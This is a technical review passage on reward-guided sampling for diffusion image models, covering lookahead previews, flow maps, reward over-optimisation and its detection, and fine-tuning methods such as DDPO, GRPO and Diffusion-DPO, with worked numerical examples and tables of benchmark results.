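Kim and colleagues propose Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance (LiDAR) as an alternative to gradient guidance. It generates and scores one batch of coarse finished images before the main run, then uses them to steer every step of that run without a backward pass.

### Why finished images are enough

Estimating the expected future reward directly means running new rollouts from every x_t. Bayes' rule offers a way around this:

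p(x_0 | x_t) = p(x_0) × p(x_t | x_0) / p_t(x_t)

The term p(x_t | x_0) is the probability density of getting x_t by adding noise to x_0. It comes from the forward process, so it needs no network. For Gaussian noise it is proportional to

exp(−|x_t − x_0|² / (2σ_t²))

The denominator p_t(x_t) is the average of p(x_t | x_0) over all the images the model makes for the prompt. Substituting both into log E[exp(λ × r(x_0)) | x_t] gives

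expected future reward = log( average of [p(x_t | x_0) × exp(λ × r(x_0))] / average of p(x_t | x_0) )

Both averages are now taken over ordinary finished images sampled independently of x_t, so we can use the same batch at every step and for every noisy image. The gradient has a simple formula because x_t appears only in its distance to each finished image.

Suppose there are n previews with rewards r_1 to r_n. Each preview gets two weights, and each set of weights is scaled to add up to 1:

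plain weight ∝ exp(−|x_t − preview|² / (2σ_t²))

reward weight ∝ exp(λ × reward − |x_t − preview|² / (2σ_t²))

The gradient of the estimated expected future reward is then

guidance = sum over previews of (reward weight − plain weight) × preview / σ_t²

A preview's plain weight is the probability that x_t came from it, if the previews were the only possible images. Its reward weight is the same probability after tilting. By Tweedie's formula, adding the guidance to the model's score moves the denoised estimate by the reward-weighted average of the previews minus their plain average.

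For example, take one preview at −1 with reward 0 and another at +1 with reward 1, and let x_t = 0, σ = 1 and λ = 1. The previews are equally far away, so both plain weights are 0.5. The reward weights are 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 and e/(1 + e) = 0.73. The guidance is

(0.27 − 0.5) × (−1) + (0.73 − 0.5) × (+1) = +0.46

The denoised estimate moves from 0 to 0.46, which is the average under the tilted distribution. In the earlier toy case with λ = 2, the same two previews also give the correct tilted estimate of 0.81. The formula is exact in these cases because the two previews are the only possible images.

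### What the previews buy

In practice, LiDAR makes the previews with a fast solver that takes three to eight steps, or with a distilled model, which is a network trained to imitate the original in very few steps. The main sampler then runs as usual from fresh noise, with the guidance added to its score. Kim and colleagues used ImageReward to score the previews and tested the results on the GenEval prompts. The scores below are averages over four images per prompt, and the times are for making four images on one A100 GPU:

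| Model | Previews | ImageReward | HPS | GenEval | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 100 steps | None | −0.001 | 0.263 | 0.426 | 7 |
| | 50, five steps each | 0.384 | 0.276 | 0.478 | 13.4 |
| SDXL, 100 steps | None | 0.722 | 0.292 | 0.545 | 42 |
| | 50, eight steps each | 0.994 | 0.300 | 0.585 | 98 |
| | 100, one step each | 1.006 | 0.302 | 0.598 | 79 |
| SDXL, 50 steps | None | 0.538 | 0.278 | 0.510 | 21 |
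| | 16, one step each | 0.850 | 0.294 | 0.576 | 27 |
| | 100, one step each | 0.954 | 0.297 | 0.588 | 58 |

The two held-out metrics, HPS and GenEval, rose in every row. GenEval gains were about 5 points, well above the standard error of roughly 1 point for this many images. With 16 one-step previews, SDXL at 50 steps gained 6.6 points, took 6 seconds longer, and did better than unguided SDXL at 100 steps. Memory use matched that of ordinary sampling.

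DATE, the gradient method that adjusts the text embedding, reached its best GenEval score on SDXL by updating the embedding at every step, which took 499 seconds for four images. LiDAR matched that score about 9.5 times faster.

Very small batches also help. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, three five-step previews raised GenEval from 0.426 to 0.449 and added only half a second. With three steps per preview, GenEval rose to 0.439, which could be chance, although ImageReward also rose, from −0.001 to 0.109.

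LiDAR's reported times look somewhat better than they would for a single image, because four images share one set of previews. Making and scoring 50 previews took 6.3 of the 13.4 seconds, about as long as making three or four ordinary images. A user who wants only one picture could spend that time on best-of-4. In the same series of tests, best-of-4 scored 0.739 on ImageReward, compared with 0.384 for a single LiDAR image. The best of four LiDAR images scored 0.969, higher than either method alone.

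A closer baseline would take the starting noise of the best preview and denoise it again with the full number of steps, much as Ye and colleagues did in their noise search. The published tables don't include this comparison, so it isn't clear how much the guidance adds beyond selecting a good preview.

The results on FLUX are weaker. The previews came from an eight-step distilled version of the model:

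| Previews | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.019 | 0.645 |
| 3 | 1.038 | 0.663 |
| 50 | 1.114 | 0.668 |
| 100 | 1.198 | 0.667 |

Three previews account for most of the gain in GenEval. Increasing the number from 50 to 100 raised ImageReward as much as increasing it from 3 to 50, but did not change the GenEval score. The extra reward may reflect something other than prompt fidelity, or GenEval may miss some of the improvement, since its detector rated FLUX.1-dev about 10 points lower than people did.

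### Why the other scores rise too

Unlike universal guidance, LiDAR raised HPS and GenEval along with ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Kim and colleagues explain this by showing that previews with high ImageReward scores usually score well on the other two. A gradient can point toward any change that raises the reward, including one that no real image would contain, while LiDAR's guidance can only point from some images the model has made toward others.

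The choice of reward matters. The GenEval score was 0.478 with ImageReward as the reward and 0.454 with CLIP. Steering away from low-reward previews alone had little effect on the CLIP score. Two earlier methods, designed to keep a sampler away from unsafe or repeated images, scored 0.271 and 0.272 when given these previews as examples to avoid, compared with 0.271 for unguided sampling and 0.278 for LiDAR.

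### What λ = 5000 does

Kim and colleagues fixed λ at 5000 for nearly all their image experiments because every metric improved as λ rose. At that value, the stated target is almost pure reward maximisation. LiDAR's images are still varied, which shows that it doesn't reach this target.

Such a large λ is probably useful because the latent has so many dimensions. Suppose that the squared distances from x_t to two previews differ by 1,000, which averages only 0.06 for each of the 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent. At σ = 1, the logarithms of their plain weights differ by 500, so the nearer preview has practically all the plain weight. With λ = 5, even a reward advantage of 2 adds only 10 to the farther preview's log weight. The nearer preview then has practically all the reward weight too, so the guidance is practically zero. With λ = 5000, a reward advantage of 0.1 adds 500,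 which is enough to give the two previews equal reward weights.

In a batch of 50 previews, λ mostly determines how far away a better preview can be and still attract the sampler. Once the noise falls to σ = 0.1, the same two previews differ by 50,000, which is more than any plausible difference in ImageReward can offset. Both sets of weights then concentrate on the nearest preview and the guidance fades out, so it acts mainly while the layout is forming.

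Two further settings depart from the formula. The first multiplies the guidance by a factor s, which is 12.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 8 for SDXL and 40 for FLUX, although the derivation requires s = 1. In the worked example, s = 12.5 would move the denoised estimate to 5.8, far from both images. With s above 1, the steered score generally doesn't belong to any noised distribution of images, which is also a problem with classifier-free guidance. The second setting turns the guidance off partway through sampling. With time running from 1 (pure noise) to 0, guidance stops at 0.2 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and at 0.95 for FLUX.

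An experiment on small molecules used settings closer to the theory, with λ = 1.5 and s = 1. The reward was the number of rings in a molecule, and its average rose from 1.75 without previews to 3.39 with 1,024 previews.

Kim and colleagues also measured the error in the expected future reward directly, and found that it stayed much lower than that of the naive estimate as λ grew. They computed the reference value by applying the same distance-weighted formula to 100 full-quality images. The test therefore shows that coarse previews can stand in for full-quality ones, but not whether 100 images are enough to represent everything x_t could become.

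### Coarse previews and gaps in coverage

Previews can guide sampling only toward features that appear in at least one of them. If one coarse preview in 20 shows both a yellow bird and a black motorcycle, a set of 50 has a 92 percent chance of including at least one such image, while a set of three has a 14 percent chance. If no preview has the bird, the guidance points toward whichever failed preview the reward model scores highest.

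The guidance also moves the image in very few directions. It is a weighted sum of previews whose weights add up to zero, so 50 previews span at most 49 of the 16,384 dimensions. The model's own score has to supply the rest. A handful of directions may be enough to place a bright region beside a dark one, but this limit makes LiDAR a poor tool for details that are wrong in every preview.

More previews improve coverage but make the finished images more alike. Kim and colleagues suggest that avoiding more low-reward previews restricts the sampler more. Another explanation may be that the best preview in a larger batch stands out more, so every run moves toward it. The loss of diversity is still much smaller than with SMC.

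### What the two scaling theorems guarantee

The first theorem bounds the total variation distance between the true reward-tilted distribution and the one LiDAR would produce with unlimited previews. The bound is a constant times 1/√δ, where δ is the number of steps in each preview, so quadrupling the steps halves the bound.

The constant is the difficulty. Its proof includes the factor

exp(λ × (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward))

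At λ = 5000, a reward range of 0.01 makes this factor e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for previews of three to eight steps. The proof also assumes s = 1, guidance at every noise level and a simple stochastic solver for the previews, but the experiments used faster solvers and distilled models.

The second theorem describes how the estimate of expected future reward depends on the number of previews, n. For a fixed x_t, the estimate approaches the value that unlimited previews of the same quality would give. For large n, its error is approximately normal, with a standard error proportional to 1/√n. (The printed theorem divides the variance by √n, but the central limit theorem used in its proof divides it by n.) More previews therefore reduce the sampling error, but not the error caused by the coarseness of each preview.

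The number of previews needed depends on how uneven the weights are. At very high noise the distances hardly matter, so the weights vary mainly with exp(λ × reward). If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.72, roughly the value for Stable Diffusion 1.5, then at λ = 5 it would take about 425,000 previews to bring the standard error of the logarithm down to 1. ImageReward's upper limit makes the real number smaller, but the experiments use a λ a thousand times larger. The theorem covers only the estimate at a single x_t and doesn't bound the error in the finished images.

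The theorems support the idea that more previews, and better ones, should help, but the case for using 50 rough previews is based on the measured scores.

### Learning to jump to the end

LiDAR uses the same previews whatever x_t looks like, so they become less relevant as an image takes shape. A flow map instead previews the image in progress. It is a network trained to jump from x_t to the end of its ODE path in one or a few steps. In the toy case with two images, where the denoised estimate was 0.12, the flow map returns +1, the endpoint of the ODE path.

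*Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the denoised estimate in gradient guidance with a flow map's prediction of the final sample. Training a four-step flow map from FLUX.1-dev took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs. Once trained, the map works with any reward, but the guidance still needs a backward pass.

The flow map also simplifies the weights needed to correct the guided sampler with SMC. The logarithm of a particle's weight is the predicted final reward added up over time. In a two-dimensional test with 10,000 particles, the flow-map version resampled only 6 times and recovered the target shape. Versions that used the denoised estimate, or no prediction at all, resampled more than 150 times and collapsed. For images, Sabour and colleagues gave up exact sampling and kept the highest-scoring particles instead.

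They steered with a sum of PickScore, HPS v2, ImageReward and CLIPScore, and measured GenEval:

| Method | GenEval | Function evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev alone | 0.65 | 180 |
| Flow map alone | 0.62 | 16 |
| FLUX.1-dev, best-of-N | 0.75 | 1,440 |
| Flow map, best-of-N | 0.73 | 128 |
| Guided search, denoised estimate | 0.75 | 350 |
| Guided search, four-step diffusion preview | 0.75 | 1,400 |
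| Guided search, four-step flow map | 0.79 | 1,400 |

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in the quality of the preview. Four ordinary diffusion steps did no better than the denoised estimate, while four flow-map steps added 4 points. But the flow map with best-of-N had already reached 0.73 with less than a tenth of the evaluations, and these counts exclude the backward passes.

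On UniGenBench++, a benchmark of 600 varied prompts, the reward came from asking a vision-language model whether the prompt was a correct caption for the image. Guided search with a one-step flow map scored 74.9 percent with 3,840 evaluations, while best-of-N on FLUX.1-dev scored 73.8 percent with 11,520. Best-of-N on FLUX-schnell scored highest, without guidance. Sabour and colleagues warn that the search exploits loopholes in the question unless its wording is detailed.

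### Meta Flow Maps

A flow map returns a single ending for each x_t, but the expected future reward depends on all possible endings. In the toy case, −1 is still 44 percent likely when the flow map returns +1. In *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) train a network that takes x_t and fresh random noise and returns one possible finished image. Different noises give different endings, distributed according to p(x_0 | x_t). Each ending takes one network pass instead of the rollout that makes the exact calculation so slow.

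These samples can be used to steer in two ways. The first backpropagates through the reward model and the network. The second uses only the samples' rewards, and replaces the denoised estimate with the average of the sampled endings, weighted by exp(λ × reward). It closely resembles LiDAR's method, except that the samples already depend on x_t and so need no distance weights. The second method did better than the first on a two-dimensional problem but clearly worse on images of handwritten digits, and Potaptchik and colleagues found it consistently weaker than a simple search on ImageNet. Averaging whole images appears to work less well as the number of dimensions grows, which is a concern for LiDAR too.

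They trained their largest model by adapting an existing ImageNet flow map with 675 million parameters. The added randomness reduced quality somewhat, with a four-step Fréchet distance of 1.97, compared with 1.51 for the original map. In the steering test, the model generated tabby cats, with ImageReward, PickScore or HPS v2 as the reward. Using gradients and only one sampled ending per step, it scored higher than best-of-1000 on each reward with over 100 times fewer function evaluations. Steering by PickScore also beat best-of-1000 on HPS v2, and steering by HPS v2 beat it on PickScore, so the gain wasn't limited to the reward being maximised. The margin is striking, but the test covered only one class of a model that takes labels instead of prompts.

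Potaptchik and colleagues prove that their steered distribution approaches the reward-tilted one as the numbers of steps and samples grow. The constant in their bound increases exponentially with the number of dimensions, so, like LiDAR's bound, it isn't a useful guarantee for images in practice.

In *Diamond Maps*, Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026) independently developed the same kind of network, along with a way to reuse ordinary flow maps. The reuse method adds a little noise to x_t before each jump, so that repeated jumps end in different places. The endpoints don't have the right probabilities, and the exact correction proved too hard to balance in high dimensions, so the image experiments weight them by reward alone. On a flow map made from FLUX.1-dev, the method reached 0.79 on GenEval in 483 seconds. Guidance with a single jump reached 0.74 in 46 seconds, and best-of-N reached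 0.75 in 703 seconds. On SANA-Sprint, a much faster model, the method raised GenEval from 0.70 to 0.83 in 10 seconds, while best-of-N took 15 seconds to reach 0.79.

The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes another variant, strong stochastic flow maps, which reproduce the individual paths of a stochastic sampler as well as the distribution of their endpoints.

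LiDAR's 0.668 on FLUX is an average over unselected images, so it is not directly comparable with these higher scores. Holderrieth and colleagues return the highest-scoring image from all their jumps, and Sabour and colleagues keep the best particles of a search. Both also steer with four reward models, while LiDAR used one. LiDAR needs no new training and no reward gradient, so it is the easiest of these methods to add to an existing model, especially one that already has a fast distilled version that can make the previews.

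## When the reward rises and the image does not improve

Using 100 LiDAR previews instead of 50 on FLUX raised ImageReward but not GenEval, and universal guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised ImageReward while lowering GenEval. Both may be signs of reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, in which steering exploits a reward model's mistakes.

### What counts as over-optimisation

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give a formal definition. Let R′ be the reward that a method maximises and R the true quality of an image. R′ is hackable if some way of generating images achieves the highest possible average R′ and still has

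average R after maximising R′ < average R of the original model

The definition is strict because it requires the result to be worse than no steering. Suppose people prefer moderately steered images to unsteered ones 65 percent of the time, and strongly steered images to unsteered ones only 55 percent of the time. The extra steering made the images worse, but the definition excludes this case because they are still better than the originals. The broader meaning, that the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, is more useful for choosing a steering strength. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024), an early study, demonstrated this in text-to-image training and found that better-calibrated rewards reduced it.

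Sampling the reward-tilted distribution exactly wouldn't solve the problem, because the reward model's errors are part of that distribution. If two images are equally likely under the original model and the worse one scores 0.2 higher, then at λ = 10 the worse image becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the better one.

### Three forms and how to detect them

| What goes wrong | Example | Measures that can detect it |
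|---|---|---|
| The image is one the original model would almost never make | A nearly black picture in place of a white cat | Distance from the original model's images (CMMD or FID), prompt checks |
| The image looks plausible but suits the reward model's bias | A stylised picture that ignores part of the prompt | A scorer trained on different data for a different task, human raters |
| Each image is good but they are nearly all alike | Particles that collapse into copies | Average distance between images for the same prompt |

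Tang and colleagues distinguish between the first two forms. They attribute the first to improbable noise, because the diffusion network makes large errors on inputs unlike those it saw in training. In the second, the reward model has a shortcut that lets an image score higher without being better, and the images that exploit it are hard to tell from the diffusion model's usual output.

Different rewards lead to different shortcuts. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro on several rewards. Janus-Pro generates images token by token instead of by diffusion. Training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated colours and made the images match their prompts less well. Training on an object detector's score produced simple scenes with the object in the centre, and lowered the preference and aesthetic scores. Neither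 problem would have shown up in a measure of the same kind as the reward.

Reward models can also be biased when they score unfinished images. In *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues scored partly denoised images from FLUX.1-dev. The reward models tended to score cartoonish images, whose strong edges appear early, higher than images that would become more detailed later. A search that drops low scorers at this stage can therefore favour cartoons even if the reward model ranks finished images correctly. Yu and colleagues retrained the reward models to predict the finished image's score from a partly denoised one, using 5,000 prompts and no new human ratings.

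Images can lose variety even when the reward model judges each one correctly. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues selected images by how confidently a classifier recognised the intended class. This caused variety to collapse, which they call "verifier hacking".

### When verifiers disagree

Ma and colleagues also used best-of-N with different rewards on FLUX.1-dev and measured prompt fidelity with T2I-CompBench. Each search used 64 candidates:

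| Reward used for search | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Counting | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| Ensemble of all three | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

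Searching by aesthetic score lowered five of the six results. Only the drop in texture was large; the others were 0.013 or less and could be due to chance. The aesthetic predictor does not use the prompt, so an attractive image with the wrong material can score highest. ImageReward scores images against the prompt, and searching with it raised all six results.

On DrawBench, searching by aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 and lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69. Searching by CLIPScore raised CLIPScore to 0.82 and lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. Each search lowered the other measure by about 2 or 3 percent. The Gemini grader's overall rating rose by nearly 2 points in both cases, so Ma and colleagues conclude that the aesthetic score can be a useful reward when a user cares mainly about looks, and CLIPScore when a user cares mainly about the prompt. However, only one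 of the grader's five questions is directly about accuracy to the prompt, so its average can rise even if prompt fidelity falls.

### Does selection keep images within the learned distribution?

Ma and colleagues argue that these losses stay small because search doesn't change the model's score function. Each selected image still comes from the distribution the model learned, and search only changes which of those images the user gets.

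Best-of-N selects only among images drawn from the model's learned distribution, but this offers little protection against flaws that the model already produces often. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb or a bent racket, and the other didn't. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53 percent of pairs, ImageReward in 68 percent (counting ties as half), and the aesthetic predictor in only 42 percent. Best-of-N with the aesthetic predictor could therefore make such defects more common.

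The reward can rise without the image improving even when the score function is unchanged. Direct Noise Optimization, from Tang and colleagues, doesn't change the network, but it turned a black duck white. Best-of-N is safer because it selects only once, while methods that select at every step or follow a gradient for many rounds can drift much further.

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, compared these approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the aesthetic score as the reward and 45 prompts that each named an animal. GPT-4o chose between each method's image and an unsteered one:

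| Method | Aesthetic score | Wins against unsteered images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.37 | – | 0.04 minutes |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 56% | 1.6 minutes |
| Direct Noise Optimization | 9.04 | 42% | 5 minutes |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 60% | 5 minutes |

With 45 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of these results clearly differs from a tie. Best-of-50 showed no sign of harm, which supports Ma and colleagues, but its higher score also brought no clear improvement. Noise optimisation raised the score five times as much as best-of-50 and had the lowest win rate.

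### MIRA and drift in the output

Zhai and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to the optimiser drifting away from the ordinary generated images a reward model learns from, which makes the model's scores unreliable. When the researchers asked for a fly and maximised the aesthetic score, Direct Noise Optimization returned a high-scoring picture with no fly in it.

Direct Noise Optimization already has a penalty for improbable noise. Zhai and colleagues argue that controlling the noise can't control the image, because a small change in noise can become a large change in the output. They prove this for a simple process in which each step multiplies the current value by θ and adds random noise with standard deviation σ. When θ is greater than 1 and there are many steps, the KL divergence between the outputs from two starting values z₁ and z₂ is approximately

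(θ² − 1) × (z₁ − z₂)² / (2σ²)

With σ = 1 and starting noises 0.1 apart, the divergence is 0.5 for θ = 10 and 50 for θ = 100. No single limit on the distance between noises keeps the divergence small for every θ.

The proof doesn't quite address the penalty it is meant to criticise, because Tang and colleagues test whether noise looks random, not whether it is close to where it started. A simpler objection to their test is that nearly every image the model can make, good or bad, comes from noise that looks random, so an optimiser can pass the test and still choose the rare noise whose image best exploits the reward model.

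MIRA penalises a change in the output instead. It first generates an image from the original noise and adds up the squared length of the model's score at every step, weighted by the noise variance, to get S₀. It then repeats the following for 50 rounds:

1. Generate an image from the current noise and compute the same sum, S.
2. Compute the loss, −reward + β × (S₀ − S).
3. Change the noise in the direction that lowers the loss.

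The term S₀ − S is meant to approximate an upper bound on the KL divergence between the image distributions that the two noises produce, but the approximation is rough. KL divergence can't be negative, whereas this term can, and it penalises only a decrease in S. Two very different images with equal sums get no penalty. The experiments also optimise the noise at every step, which fixes the image and leaves no distributions to compare. It is safer to treat the penalty as a practical rule and judge it by its results.

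As an independent check, Zhai and colleagues generated 900 ordinary images and computed the CMMD distance between them and each method's output. MIRA's output was closer to the ordinary images, at 0.063, than Direct Noise Optimization's, at 0.281.

In a study with 100 volunteers, people preferred MIRA's images to those of Direct Noise Optimization 80.3 percent of the time. This test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, animal prompts and the aesthetic score. On SDXL, with HPS v2 as the reward and more varied prompts, people preferred MIRA's images only 55.75 percent of the time. On the one-step model SDXL-Turbo, they preferred MIRA's images to ReNO's 63.35 percent of the time.

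The study shows that people disliked the over-optimised images, especially those from the older model. It doesn't show that they would prefer MIRA's images to ordinary ones or to those from best-of-N, because the volunteers never made those comparisons. MIRA avoided over-optimisation partly by optimising very little. It raised the aesthetic score by 0.28 in five minutes, while best-of-50 raised it by 0.74 in under two minutes. When Zhai and colleagues gave the two methods in each comparison equal time and used GPT-4o as the judge, MIRA won 53 percent of comparisons with best-of-50 and only 38 percent of those with DAS, the tempered form of SMC.

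### Ensembles and mixed rewards

Combining rewards helps when their errors differ, as it did for Ma and colleagues on DrawBench. On T2I-CompBench, however, their ensemble scored below ImageReward alone in every category because one of its three rewards was the aesthetic predictor. Adding a reward that does not measure what the user wants can make an ensemble worse than its best member.

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS and the object detector together, the scores were more balanced, but the images still had over-saturated colours and defects in limbs and objects. They therefore built ArtifactReward, a reward based on asking a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic defects, and tuned the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward ranked the clean image higher in 80 percent of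 the test pairs. Adding it to HPS and the detector raised the realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.48 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52.

On the same benchmark, training on HPS alone raised the realism score from the original model's 0.36 to 0.45. By that measure, the model had improved overall even though it had learned to exploit the reward.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found similar limits in diffusion training. Models trained only on GenEval drew the right objects but often left out the background. Adding HPS restored richer scenes and delayed the shortcuts, but the shortcuts could still dominate after enough training, so they still recommend stopping early.

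Other rewards can also be used to detect over-optimisation without becoming part of the target. He and colleagues compare how an image ranks within its batch on the training reward with how it ranks on ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. If it beats 95 percent of the batch on the training reward but only 40 and 50 percent on the other two, which average 45 percent, its warning score is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. They found that penalising only the roughly 10 percent of images with the highest warning scores was enough to prevent over-optimisation in their training runs. The comparison needs only scores, so a search over finished images could use it too.

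### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty keeps a trained model close to the original one. In May 2026, Liang and colleagues reported that the penalty mainly delays over-optimisation. The reward rose more slowly with the penalty, but when models trained with and without it reached about the same reward, their images had similar flaws. The researchers based this on inspecting images and gave no measurements.

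The finding is consistent with the mathematics, because a KL penalty penalises every departure from the original model, whether it adds a missing bird or exploits the reward model. Lowering λ at test time should reduce over-optimisation by reducing the reward, but it also does not separate good changes from bad ones.

Other training results are more favourable. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that an adaptive KL penalty led to fewer blank white backgrounds while the reward stayed high. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, it reports a slightly lower PickScore with a KL penalty (23.31 versus 23.41) and a slightly higher ImageReward (1.28 versus 1.24). In *iADD*'s (2026) experiments, a KL penalty made training more robust to over-optimisation but limited the model's performance.

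*TMPO* (2026) instead attributes the problem to reward maximisation and trains FLUX.1-dev to match a distribution based on the reward. This increased diversity by an average of 9.1 percent over the best existing methods. Matching a distribution can preserve variety, but it still makes an image more likely if the reward model overrates it.

These disagreements are easier to settle when methods are compared at the same reward, since a weaker method will usually do less damage because it has changed the images less. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trains with each method until the aesthetic score is near 6.0, then compares the other metrics. The same comparison would suit steering methods.

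### Can held-out metrics prove an improvement?

A held-out metric can share the reward's errors. Suppose the reward and the held-out metric are each the sum of true quality, an error common to both, and a separate error. If these four components are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, best-of-16 raises the reward by 3.06 on average. The held-out metric rises by 2.04 on average, but half of that is shared error, and true quality rises by only 1.02.

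An experiment from November 2026 shows how misleading this can be. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, treat the network's predictions along the denoising path as numbers that a reward gradient can change directly. This avoids the backward pass through the diffusion network. To keep the images realistic, a stabiliser pulls the early predictions back toward what the network would have predicted. The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPS v2 as the reward:

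| Method | HPS v2 (reward) | PickScore | VQAScore | ImageReward | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.48 | 20.72 | 70.4 | 0.015 | 135 |
| Best-of-20 | 28.14 | 21.45 | 78.0 | 0.643 | – |
| Trajectory optimisation, no stabiliser | 44.49 | 23.42 | 71.4 | −0.038 | 236 |
| Trajectory optimisation, stabiliser | 40.75 | 23.41 | 79.2 | 0.702 | 131 |

Without the stabiliser, the images became visibly noisier, the FID worsened sharply and ImageReward fell below its starting value. PickScore, however, was as high as with the stabiliser. PickScore and HPS v2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so they probably share many errors. A researcher who used PickScore as the only held-out metric would have reported a large improvement.

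The stabilised method improved every measure, but by much less than you would expect from its reward. It took about as long as best-of-20 and raised HPS v2 nearly four times as much, but raised VQAScore and ImageReward only slightly more. Similarly, on FLUX.1-dev, its gain over the unsteered model was 5.7 times that of best-of-10 on HPS v2 but only 1.25 times on ImageReward.

A gain on a held-out metric is stronger evidence of a better image when the metric differs from the reward in its network, training data and kind of judgement. For example, when HPS v2 is the reward, an object-by-object check is a better test than PickScore. Even then, the reward and the metric may share weaknesses, such as failing to notice malformed objects, as most scorers do.

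### Checking with people

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in scores while people find the images worse or see undesirable patterns in them. An automatic judge can only partly replace human judges. Zhai and colleagues told GPT-4o to prefer soft, natural lighting and to avoid vibrant colours and extreme sharpening. These same qualities distinguish MIRA's images from those of Direct Noise Optimization. The human result is more convincing because their volunteers received no such instructions.

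Human studies in this field are often small. Zhang and colleagues had two people rate 50 images per method on a scale from 1 to 5, and their own method received the highest ratings. A more useful study would compare steered images with best-of-N images that took the same time to make, and include unsteered images to show whether steering helped. Showing raters several images for each prompt would also reveal any loss of variety.

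## Test-time steering compared with fine-tuning

Steering uses extra computation for every image, while fine-tuning uses it once, during training. The usual goal of both is high reward without moving far from the original model, and both can exploit the same mistakes in a reward model. The better choice depends on how well each method achieves that goal and on how many images will be generated, since the computation used for training is spread across all of them.

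### Policy gradients

DDPO (2023) treats denoising as a series of decisions. The state is the current noisy image, the action is the next one, and the reward arrives only when the image is finished. The objective is the average of r(x_0) over the model's own images. With θ standing for the weights, its gradient is

average of [r(x_0) × sum over steps of the gradient of log p_θ(next x | current x)]

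A stochastic sampler draws each next state from a normal distribution, so this probability is easy to compute. The reward itself needs no gradient.

Suppose one step draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one run it draws −1 and the finished image scores 0.3. In another it draws 0.5 and the image scores 0.9. Subtracting the average reward of 0.6 makes the update less noisy, and the two runs then push the mean up by −0.3 × −1 = 0.3 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. However, every step in a run gets credit for the same final reward, including steps that made the image worse, so the method needs many images to find out which steps helped.

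Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) came from language models. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO (both 2025) brought it to image generators. For each prompt, the model makes a group of images, and each image gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 give advantages of −1.41, −0.47, 0.78 and 1.09. Training then maximises the average over images and steps of

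min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage) − β × KL penalty

The ratio is the probability of a step under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. Clipping keeps this ratio close to 1, so moving the weights far in one update doesn't improve the training objective. A flow model's ODE has no step probabilities, so training replaces it with an SDE, as stepwise search does. MixGRPO (2025) saves training time by using the SDE for only some of the steps.

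### Backpropagation and preference pairs

DRaFT (2023) also maximises the average of r(x_0), but it computes the gradient directly by backpropagating through the reward model, the decoder and the sampler to the weights. Direct Noise Optimization uses nearly the same backward pass to change the noise for a single image. To save memory, DRaFT can backpropagate through only the last few sampling steps, and DRaFT-1 uses just the final one. AlignProp is a similar method. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* that such methods need fewer images to learn than policy gradients do, but depend on brittle reward gradients, which often lead to severe over-optimisation.

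Diffusion-DPO (2023) needs no reward model and generates no images during training. It starts from the reward-tilted distribution, for which λ × r(x) = log(p*(x)/p(x)) + log Z. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula for a preferred and a rejected image makes log Z cancel. What remains is a probability that depends only on the trained model and the original, so people's choices can train the model directly. Language models can compute these probabilities exactly, but diffusion models have to approximate them, as *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) points out. Diffusion-DPO adds noise to both images and uses denoising errors instead:

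improvement = original model's squared error − trained model's squared error

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−β × (improvement on preferred − improvement on rejected))))

If denoising improves by 0.0003 on the preferred image and worsens by 0.0002 on the rejected one, β = 2,000 gives a probability of 73 percent and a loss of 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so a model can lower it by denoising rejected images worse, without getting any better at the preferred ones.

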